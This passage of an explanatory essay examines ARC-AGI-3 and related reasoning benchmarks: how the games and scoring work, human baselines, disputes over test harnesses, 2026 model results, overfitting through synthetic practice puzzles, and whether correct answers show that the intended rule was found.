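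Louapre's solution is the most careful. A language model translates each guess into a program, and a computer plays out 100 random continuations of the game to check whether the guess and the true rule always allow the same cards. Suppose the rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card was red. Only red cards can be legal from then on, so a model that guesses "only red cards" gets full credit, because the two rules allow the same cards for the rest of the game.

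## Games without instructions in ARC-AGI-3

A player of the 2-4-6 game or Eleusis chooses what to test, but knows from the start what kind of rule to look for and how to win. ARC Prize's third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small video games without instructions, so the player also has to find out what the controls do, how the objects on the screen behave and what counts as winning. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, although it scores 70.3% when ARC Prize runs it with simpler software.

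### How the games work

ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Each game uses some of seven possible actions: five keys, an undo button and selecting a cell. An action may set off a short animation, but otherwise nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

Suppose a game opens with a small red square, a wall with a gap in it and a hollow yellow square. The player presses the first key, and the red square moves up. After trying the other keys, the player can steer the red square but doesn't know where it should go. Moving it onto the yellow square might end the level, which would reveal the goal. In the second level, the wall might have no gap until the red square touches a new blue shape. The third might have two blue shapes that the player has to touch in the right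 order. Someone who finished the first level by wandering, without noticing what ended it, would have learned little that helps with the second.

This example is invented, but levels in the real games build on earlier ones in the same way. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers consider it a flaw if later levels are only bigger versions of the first.

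ARC Prize divides the ability it wants to measure into exploring, building a model of how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it. The earlier ARC benchmarks mainly tested model-building, because they supplied all the evidence and the goal. A player who is bad at any of the four will do badly in ARC-AGI-3, so a low score alone doesn't show what went wrong.

The games, like the grid puzzles, are meant to require only core knowledge. They contain no letters or numbers, no pictures of familiar things such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". ARC Prize refers to the games by codes such as "ls20" and keeps their descriptive names secret, because a name could give away the goal.

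### Checks on new games

Each game must differ from existing video games and from the others in the benchmark. To check this, ARC Prize asks whether one program could solve two of the games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. For example, two games that each have a 200-line solution fail the check if a single program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both.

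This test is lenient because it catches only near-copies. If the separate solutions are already about as short as possible, the joint program can't be much shorter than the longer one, so it can be half their combined length only if the second game needs almost no extra code. If two solutions of about 200 lines each shared half their code, the joint program would need about 300 lines and the games would pass easily. A system could therefore still benefit from having practised on a related game.

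ARC Prize also wanted to prevent players from winning by luck. It ran a program that chose actions at random for a million steps, and required that the program beat no level after the tutorial. It also mapped levels as networks, with points for the possible states of the game and lines for the actions that lead from one state to another. Such a map can be used to calculate the chance that a random player wins, or at least to put an upper limit on it. The designers allowed a chance of at most 1 in 10,000, though they evidently made exceptions for tutorials, since a random player wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

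ARC Prize's preview competition in the summer of 2025 showed that lucky wins were a real danger. It had three public games and three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% on the hidden games with a small neural network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen. The second-placed entry, which scored 6.71%, kept a map of the states it had visited. Both explored as widely as they could to find a winning combination.

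The finished benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the Kaggle competition. In ARC-AGI-2, public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. ARC-AGI-3's public games are only meant to demonstrate the format, and the private ones mostly use different mechanics.

The paper also calls the private games much harder, but ARC Prize's current testing policy says the opposite about the semi-private set. One early result fits the paper better. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Whichever set is harder, a score on the public games is a poor substitute for one on the private games.

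### What people can do

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at a game, usually limited to 20 minutes, and received $115–140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The typical successful attempt took about eight minutes.

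ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarises the results as "Humans score 100%". As with ARC-AGI-2, this is true of people as a group but not of the average person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each public game. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 out of 14 finished bp35. Across the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI later used the recorded games to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the scale that ARC Prize uses for AI models.

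### Scoring by number of actions

That scale is Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"), which compares the number of actions an AI takes with a human baseline. It attempts to apply Chollet's definition of intelligence, since a player who needs fewer actions has learned the game from less experience. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one.

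If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI completes it in *a* actions, the level score is:

*S* = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

A level that the AI doesn't complete scores zero. For a game with *n* levels, of which the AI completes the first *k*, the game score *G* is the smaller of these two quantities:

- weighted average = (1 × *S₁* + 2 × *S₂* + … + *n* × *Sₙ*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)
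- limit = (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

The final score is the average of *G* over all the games. Later levels have more weight because they require a fuller understanding of the game.

Suppose a game has five levels, and an AI completes the first three with 100%, 50% and 10% of human efficiency:

| Level | Weight | Efficiency (*h* / *a*) | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
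| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 4 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.53 and the weights to 15, so the AI scores 10.2% for the game. The limit of 6/15, or 40%, has no effect here. Without the squaring, the AI would have scored 15.3%. In an official test, it would have scored exactly 10%. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so the AI would never have finished level 3.

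The limit matters when an AI plays very efficiently but doesn't finish the game. If it completed only the first four levels and earned the maximum of 1.15 on each, its weighted average would be 76.7%, but the limit would reduce this to 66.7%.

The equation in the technical paper squares the cap as well as the efficiency, which would allow a level score of 1.32. But the paper's text and ARC Prize's current documentation both give the maximum as 1.15.

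#### The human baseline

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records a change to the baseline on 14 April, soon after the launch. The baseline was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best human player. This partly measured luck, because in one level an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest actions. The baseline is now the median number of actions among players who completed the level, or the higher of the middle two if the number of players is even. ARC Prize also raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15, so that a player who did very well on most levels could make up for a weak one. ARC Prize reports that the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

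Some readers considered the scoring unfair to AI. A forum commenter, momom2, called the contrast between 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to produce a striking result. momom2 objected that the formula severely penalises any performance below human level and gives almost no credit for exceeding it.

This has some merit. The baseline excludes people who failed to complete a level, and the squaring makes low scores even lower. In a six-level game, completing only the first level at full human efficiency earns 4.8%. A model could therefore score 0.5% overall with quite different performances, either by doing this in about one game in ten or by completing the first level of every game at about a third of human efficiency.

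But the formula can't explain the whole gap. A model that finished every level of every game using five times as many actions as the baseline would still score 4%. Models that scored below 1% must have left most of the levels unfinished.

### Scores below 1%

At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. Newer models did no better that spring. ddxgz reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

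ARC Prize investigated those two models in May and described its method in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The researchers collected the models' moves and written reasoning from the public games and wrote out a winning strategy for each game. They then had AI coding agents compare the reasoning with the strategy and look for mistakes that recurred across games. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the analysis covered 160 runs, and ARC Prize concluded that systematic reasoning errors explained both models' scores.

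Such a comparison can show where a model's reasoning departed from a winning strategy, but is less useful for showing why. The model might have misread the grid, drawn a bad conclusion from what it saw, or lost track of something it had worked out earlier.

A test in the technical paper makes the first explanation unlikely, at least for some games. Researchers at Duke University built software that let a model write Python code to search the record of its past moves. In a version of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this software and 97.1% with it, so it could evidently read the grid and use the controls. In bp35, a game that few people finished, it scored 0.0% with and without the software.

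ARC Prize regards these results as evidence that specially built software doesn't reliably help with new games, since the researchers had only three of the public games to work from when they designed theirs. The results also suggest that much of the models' difficulty in tr87 came from having to keep track of what had happened.

### The dispute over the harness

A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, what it remembers and which tools it has. It matters more in ARC-AGI-3 than in the earlier ARC benchmarks because a game can take hundreds of moves. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so a full record of a game can soon become too long for a model to read at once.

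In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, a record at the time. OpenAI found this puzzlingly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and completed the video game Pokémon FireRed. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blame the official harness for much of the model's confusion. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which is only about 40 screens at one character per cell.

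OpenAI's own products keep the model's reasoning and use what OpenAI calls compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has become too long and then continues. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that the official harness tested the model in a setup that it was not trained for and that few customers would use.

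ARC Prize kept its harness simple partly because differences in scores are easier to attribute to the models when every model receives the same information in the same way. A more elaborate harness can also contain its developers' own insights into the games. To show an extreme case, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying a person's moves. ARC Prize also argues that a truly general AI shouldn't need outside help designed for a particular task, since the human testers had none.

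Schema is a less extreme case. Zeng, Wang and colleagues present it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* as a way to make models "play like physicists". The model writes the rules of a game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what happens, and uses the program to plan. With two Claude models, Schema scored 99% on the public games. The score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the stronger model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The larger problem for ARC Prize is that people designed this method specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so some of the credit belongs to them.

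OpenAI's two settings were not designed for ARC-AGI-3, and Chollet accepted the distinction between general settings and harnesses built for the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers such harnesses off limits but general settings fair if they are available to every customer. Results from companies that use different settings may not be strictly comparable, but Chollet considered this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

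The evidence doesn't support that headline. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the semi-private games a few days earlier, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% was on the public ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's only score on the semi-private games was 7.8%, from the official harness.

OpenAI has the stronger case when the aim is to compare models with people. People in ARC Prize's study could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. Testing a model with the official harness was more like testing someone who forgets everything between moves except what they have written down. Taking useful notes is a real skill, but the human testers didn't need it. ARC Prize has the stronger case when the aim is to compare models with each other, though even a minimal harness puts a model at a disadvantage if it was trained to rely on reasoning that the harness discards.

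ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model provider's general methods for preserving reasoning and shortening long conversations.

### GPT-6 Astra

The difference between the two was very large for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, along with the cost of each run:

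| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

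With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. Even with reasoning set to "none", the model scored 34 points more than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level.

Oddly, the no-reasoning setting scored higher than the low-reasoning setting in the standard harness, by 35.2% to 17.5%. This may be chance, since ARC Prize runs each test only once. It may also be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible replies, which the standard harness lets it keep.

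Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own coverage did too. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with the 62.7% scored on the same harness. That is still an eightfold increase in two months, and OpenAI's preferred settings can't explain it. The progress also didn't come from OpenAI alone. Claude Opus 5 had already reached 30.2% in July and solved five games that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

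#### Fewer actions than people

At maximum effort with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to still need more exploration than people even after learning to finish the games. ARC Prize reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

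The result shows that GPT-6 Astra can learn these games from very little experience, but the comparison with people is not quite even. ARC Prize paid its testers for finishing games, not for using few actions. Pressing a key takes a person almost no effort, so it often makes sense to try something and see what happens. A model can reason at length before each action without losing points.

Measured by cost, people are far more efficient. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt, plus a $5 bonus if they finished.

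In its notes, the model invented a compact notation for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" was part of a plan to adjust the mechanisms coloured 8 and 10. Claude Opus 5 had also translated games into algebra. In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, it wrote programs to find a route, handle combat, predict the movements of patrols, and check its predictions against what it observed. ARC Prize attributes the results of that test to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no similar tools.

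ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's results a major milestone but did not claim the model was AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

### Results at the end of 2026

By late November, three companies had models that scored close to the maximum. The first column of scores below comes from ARC Prize's results page. Faisal gives the same scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and identifies them as provider-adapter results. The Claude Fable 5.2 score is presumably a provider-adapter result too. The standard-harness scores come from Faisal.

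| Model | Score on ARC Prize's results page | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.0% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The choice of harness changes the order of the models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the first column, but Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of it in the standard harness. The three models' scores are almost equal in the first column but span 31 points in the second. Current AI can clearly learn to play these games. The standard harness is a better measure of how well each model performs when it has to select what to keep in memory.

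ARC-AGI-3 also still separates the leading models from smaller ones that do well on static puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a similar ARC-AGI-2 score, 83.9%, but scored 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of these differences may be due to the harness, but they are large enough to suggest that working out a rule from three given examples is a different skill from finding out what to do in an unfamiliar game.

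The research group Tufa Labs won the Kaggle competition for ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 72.56%. Yi-Chia Chen, who won the ARC-AGI-2 contest, came second. The $700,000 Grand Prize went unclaimed.

Tufa Labs had also won a prize for the leading entry at the end of June, with a system called The Duck. According to ARC Prize, The Duck used a fairly small open model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion weights, and played by writing and running Python code. The software continually deleted the oldest messages to stay within the limit on how much text the model could read at once. The team found that hand-designed tools made the model play worse, and that most of their gains came from using better models and showing them the game as an image.

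Tufa Labs's final score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's in the standard harness, but its system isn't necessarily more capable. Contestants build their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, the kind of preparation ARC Prize tries to exclude from its official tests of commercial models. Their systems also play a different set of 55 games. The score is still remarkable for a system that runs offline, given that less than a year earlier the best commercial models could barely finish a tutorial.

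## How memorisation reaches inductive benchmarks too

Even when a test is private, developers can train a system on large numbers of similar puzzles, as the winners of the ARC competitions did. ARC Prize believes such training also explains some of the success of commercial models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

### Covering the space of puzzles

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a simple way to prepare a model:

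1. Ask a model to invent puzzles that resemble the public ones.
2. Have the model solve them.
3. Check the solutions automatically.
4. Train the model on the reasoning behind the correct solutions, then start again.

For example, a model might adapt the falling-squares puzzle into new ones in which the squares rise, slide sideways or fall only if they are red. If it writes each rule as a program, a computer can produce the right answers and nobody has to check them. According to ARC Prize, the loop can produce millions of puzzles. A hidden test puzzle is then likely to resemble one the model has practised, so the model may only have to recognise which familiar rule applies.

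The number of practice puzzles needed depends on how varied the test is. Suppose every puzzle combines a few ideas from a list of 100. There are 4,950 possible pairs, so 100,000 practice puzzles could cover each pair about 20 times. But there are 161,700 combinations of three ideas and about 3.9 million of four, so the same 100,000 puzzles would miss many of the three-idea combinations and nearly all of the four-idea ones. This may help explain why small trained systems did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where more of the tasks combine several rules. A model that has practised the ideas separately might still solve a puzzle that combines them in a new way, but it would then be doing some of the reasoning the test is meant to measure.

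"Memorisation" is a slightly awkward word for what ARC Prize describes, because the model has no stored answer to the test puzzle. Chollet and colleagues call the effect a new form of overfitting. They accept that it reflects real progress, because a model can benefit from it only if it can adapt to tasks somewhat different from those it has seen.

### Colour names in Gemini's reasoning

The best-known evidence for this account comes from ARC Prize's test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025. The prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or any colours, but the model's reasoning referred to a target that was "Green (3)" and a pattern that was "Magenta (6)". ARC uses these colours for 3 and 6. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model. Coincidence is unlikely, since a model that matched ten colours to ten digits at random would get both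 right only once in 90 tries.

Gemini evidently knew ARC's format well enough to recognise it from the grids alone. But it could have learned the colours without practising on any puzzles, because the public tasks have been online since 2019 and people have written about them ever since. Canary strings pose the same problem, because a model can know the marker without knowing the answers. The excerpt also doesn't show whether Google trained the model on generated puzzles, or how much its familiarity with ARC raised its score. ARC Prize acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether the overfitting was deliberate and was unsure how much it helped. Only Google could measure the effect, by training an otherwise identical model without ARC data.

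Some developers deliberately train models on ARC puzzles, and some of this training is public. NVIDIA's *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1* (2026) contains 10,000 puzzles for training language models with reinforcement learning. The model earns a reward of 1 if its grid is exactly right and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA labels the rows it displays "ultra_v3", presumably after a model that it trained on them. It excluded the public evaluation tasks of both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 from the training puzzles. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but a model can still practise on similar puzzles.

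### How much synthetic practice helps

NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, relied heavily on this kind of practice. The team generated 103,000 synthetic puzzles and expanded them into 3.2 million altered versions. Kaggle's time limit ruled out long chains of reasoning during the test, so the team did the hard reasoning beforehand, using increasingly strong open models to create the puzzles. NVIDIA says the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns". This is close to what ARC Prize means by covering the task space, although NVARC's system still had to train on the examples in each new puzzle.

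Even after all this practice, the system solved only 24% of the private tasks. The type of practice may have mattered more than the amount. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) compared sets of synthetic puzzles while keeping the network and training schedule the same. One set, Re-ARC, imitates the training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The researchers made another that imitates those of ARC-AGI-2, and training on it gave a clear advantage on ARC-AGI-2. They found that matching the synthetic data to the benchmark raised the score more than anything else they tried.

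Simply adding more puzzles can achieve nothing. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, took a later version of NVARC's model, trained it further on various sets of puzzles, and tested it on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks:

| Further training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 29.0% |
| 1,920 real tasks | 31.7% |
| 1,920 real tasks and 95,993 synthetic ones | 28.6% |

Repeated runs of the same system varied by about two points, so these differences are small. Still, there is no sign that nearly 96,000 extra puzzles helped. To make the puzzles varied, Nguyen and Trinh accepted a new rule only if it behaved differently from every existing rule on a fixed set of test grids. But the puzzles didn't look much like ARC. The output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10% of the synthetic pairs, compared with 70% of pairs in the public evaluation tasks. Resemblance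 to the test therefore seems to matter more than quantity or variety, though a model that has already practised on over three million puzzles may also have little to gain from more.

Nguyen and Trinh also tried something like the last step of ARC Prize's loop. They fine-tuned a larger reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 1,036 of its own chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers. They also improved how the model ran under Kaggle's limits, and its score rose from 26.8% to 44.0%. They attribute most of that gain to the changes in how the model ran. ARC Prize had measured 42.4% for the original model without a time limit, so the training probably added little. However, ARC Prize has millions of examples in mind, and nobody has published a test of the loop at that scale on a leading commercial model.

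### Training on the test's own examples

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million weights. They reported that it solved 41% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. This result raised a different worry, because the model's training data included the demonstration pairs from those same tasks.

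Every solver is allowed to see the demonstration pairs, and HRM never saw the answers to the test inputs, so training on the pairs wasn't cheating. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* investigated how much of HRM's score came from those pairs, and how much from a general ability learned on other tasks, by changing the training data. The original data came from 960 tasks: the 400 evaluation tasks, the 400 public training tasks and 160 from a related benchmark called ConceptARC. When ARC Prize trained HRM on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, it still solved 31%, or about three quarters of the original score.

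ARC Prize concluded that most of HRM's performance came from "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks used at evaluation time". That wording is a little misleading, because HRM couldn't memorise the answers to the test inputs, which weren't in its training data. It had to extract a rule from two or three pairs and apply it to a new grid, which is what the benchmark is supposed to require. ARC Prize itself compares the method to CompressARC, the tiny network that learns each puzzle from scratch. Dense coverage is a weaker objection to HRM than to NVARC's system, because HRM learned from hundreds of tasks instead of a hundred thousand.

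HRM also did reasonably well on tasks its developers had never seen. It solved 32% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks after training on their demonstration pairs in the same way. ARC Prize thought a model overfitted to the public tasks might have scored 10% or less.

The main limitation of this type of network is that, once trained, it can't attempt a new puzzle. When HRM answers a question, it doesn't see the demonstration pairs. It receives the test input and a code that identifies the puzzle, and it must have learned during training what that code stands for. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested how much the code matters in HRM's successor, the Tiny Recursive Model. It solved 40% of the public evaluation tasks with the correct codes and none with blank or random ones.

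That result is expected from the design, though it looks damning. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the code is the only link between the demonstration pairs and the test input. A person who never saw the examples would score zero too. The networks' scores are evidence that the training procedure can find rules from a few examples if someone runs it again for each new set of puzzles. They don't show that a trained model can work out an unfamiliar puzzle without further training.

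### Answer options that gave the answer away

Models have been able to succeed on some inductive tests without looking at the examples. RAVEN, which Chi Zhang and colleagues released in 2019, contains 70,000 computer-generated puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices. Each puzzle has eight possible answers. The program created the seven wrong ones by changing one feature of the right answer at a time. The left-hand column below shows how this might work for a large black triangle.

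| RAVEN's method | I-RAVEN's method |
|---|---|
| **large black triangle** | **large black triangle** |
| small black triangle | small black triangle |
| medium black triangle | large white triangle |
| large grey triangle | small white triangle |
| large white triangle | large black square |
| large black square | small black square |
| large black circle | large white square |
| large black pentagon | small white square |

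In the left-hand column, six of the eight figures are large, six are black and five are triangles. A solver can find the answer by choosing the most common size, colour and shape, without looking at the matrix. Sheng Hu and colleagues showed that neural networks learned to do this. Networks they trained on the answer options alone scored far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

Hu and colleagues then built a repaired version called I-RAVEN. Its program starts with the right answer and makes a copy that differs in one feature, such as size. It copies both figures with a different colour, then copies all four with a different shape. Each size, colour and shape appears four times among the eight options, so counting them doesn't identify the answer. On I-RAVEN, networks that saw only the answer options did about as well as guessing.

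RAVEN's flaw came from the program that generated its puzzles, not from leaked questions. A private test set would not have exposed it, because the same program would have generated those puzzles and the shortcut would have worked on them too. ARC puzzles don't have this particular weakness because the solver has to draw the answer instead of choosing it. But any large set of puzzles produced by one method may share regularities that its designers haven't noticed, and a model trained on enough of them can learn those regularities.

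### Defences and their costs

ARC Prize mainly counters dense coverage by drawing the private tasks from a different distribution than the public ones. In ARC-AGI-3, the private games use mostly different mechanics, so training a model on a million variations of the public games could still leave it unprepared for the test.

The drawback is that public scores become much less informative. When the public and private sets are matched for difficulty, as in ARC-AGI-2, a public score helps predict the private one, and a drop between them suggests overfitting. ARC Prize couldn't draw that conclusion from HRM's nine-point drop, because the ARC-AGI-1 sets weren't matched for difficulty. A drop is even harder to interpret when designers deliberately make the private tasks different.

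Publishing fewer examples, as ARC Prize did with ARC-AGI-3, also gives developers less to imitate. But this probably hurts independent researchers more than large companies, which can hire people to invent similar games or have their models do it. ARC Prize foresaw this. It counts training on synthetic lookalike games as "domain-specific overfitting" and says its official leaderboard discounts such gains as far as possible. That is hard to enforce, because ARC Prize can choose the harness but can't inspect a commercial model's training data. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for mistakes, the way OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified.

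Designers can replace a benchmark once models score highly on it, but models have been reaching high scores on the replacements sooner. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, but a commercial model passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within 16 months of its release. ARC Prize recorded a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's preferred settings, after about five months. These dates don't show whether the models improved through better reasoning, more practice or both.

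Each replacement is also expensive. Participation fees for ARC-AGI-3's human testers must have come to at least $55,000, not counting any bonuses or the cost of designing the games. A new benchmark also interrupts the record of progress, since 60% on one version isn't equivalent to 60% on the next.

### Practice and preparation

A natural objection to this concern about practice is that people learn by practising on similar problems. A student who works through fifty old exam papers and then solves a new question hasn't cheated, and an experienced chess player who has seen thousands of similar positions isn't just reciting. The models solved puzzles they had never seen, and if practice enabled them to do so, it gave them a real skill.

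Chollet could accept all of that. He argued that skill is poor evidence of how efficiently a system learns, not that practised systems lack skill. Aptitude tests for people have the same problem. They're supposed to show how well someone will cope with new material, but a candidate who has spent months on practice questions may score highly because of that practice. An examiner who sees only the score can't tell how much of it reflects aptitude and how much reflects preparation.

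The damage is limited with human candidates because they don't have time for much practice. ARC Prize reports that people take about five minutes on an average ARC-AGI-2 task. At that rate, someone working eight hours every day would need nearly three years to get through NVARC's 103,000 synthetic puzzles, not counting the altered versions. A system with that much practice has not shown the same ability to learn as a person who gets the same score with none.

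This reply is strong when someone wants to compare models with people, or two models whose training is secret, but it's a weaker reason to think that a practised model isn't reasoning at all. A model may have learned general methods from its practice, such as testing a rule against each example before trusting it, which would help with puzzles unlike any it had seen. To tell whether it has learned such methods or just a very long list of rules, we would need to know how far a test puzzle can differ from the practice puzzles before the model fails. Outsiders can't measure this for commercial models, because they don't know what the practice puzzles were.

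ARC Prize wants to avoid the problem by testing only systems that nobody has specially prepared. It compares them to a person who visits its testing centre for the first time, with no knowledge of the games and no advice on how to win. This is a good standard, but it will be harder to meet with each new model, because the public games, recordings of people playing them and many articles about how to solve them are now on the web, where developers collect their training data.

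## Whether a correct answer shows that the rule was found

ARC Prize marks only the output grid, so the score can't be used to tell which rule a model used. A model may produce the right grid with a rule that the puzzle's author didn't intend, much as some networks solved RAVEN puzzles by comparing the answer options. It may also find the intended rule but submit a wrong grid because it misread the puzzle.

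### Right grids from unintended rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looked for both problems by asking models to state their rules. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 tasks in ARC's format, with 30 tasks for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". ConceptARC's designers meant all of them to be easy for people.

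Three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had one attempt at each task and had to give both an output grid and a rule in plain English. The researchers presented the tasks as rows of digits in one test and as images in another. For comparison, they used unpublished data from an earlier study in which people saw the tasks as images and wrote down their rules. That study had kept people's rules only when their grids were correct.

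Beger and colleagues sorted the rules by hand, labelling a rule "intended" if it captured the concept behind the task, "unintended" if it fit the demonstrations in some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit them. When four graders independently sorted 192 of the rules, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

In one task, the input is a row of colours, each written as a digit, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours, sort them by digit and take the second smallest. This gives the correct answer, 5, for a row such as 2 5 8, but it would also give 5 for 5 2 8, where the middle colour is 2. Claude's answer to the test happened to be right, even though the numerical order of the digits shouldn't matter.

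The table gives the results for digits when the models could run Python code. The last four columns break down each solver's correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Missing or unclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
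| People (images) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% of people's. This comparison is imprecise because some of the human rules were missing or unclear. Leaving those out raises the human figure to 9%, and counting them all as unintended or incorrect raises it to 26%, almost the same as o3's. The 26% figure is unlikely, because many of those rules were probably careless descriptions of the right idea.

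A correct grid is still fairly good evidence that a model found the intended rule. By the study's figures, o3's grid was right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. It stated the intended rule for about 57% of the 480 tasks, well below its grid score of 75.6%. If people's unclear rules matched the intended rule as often as their clear ones did, people found the intended rule for at least 66% of the tasks, which would put them ahead of o3 on rules even though o3 was slightly ahead on grids.

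### Wrong grids from misread images

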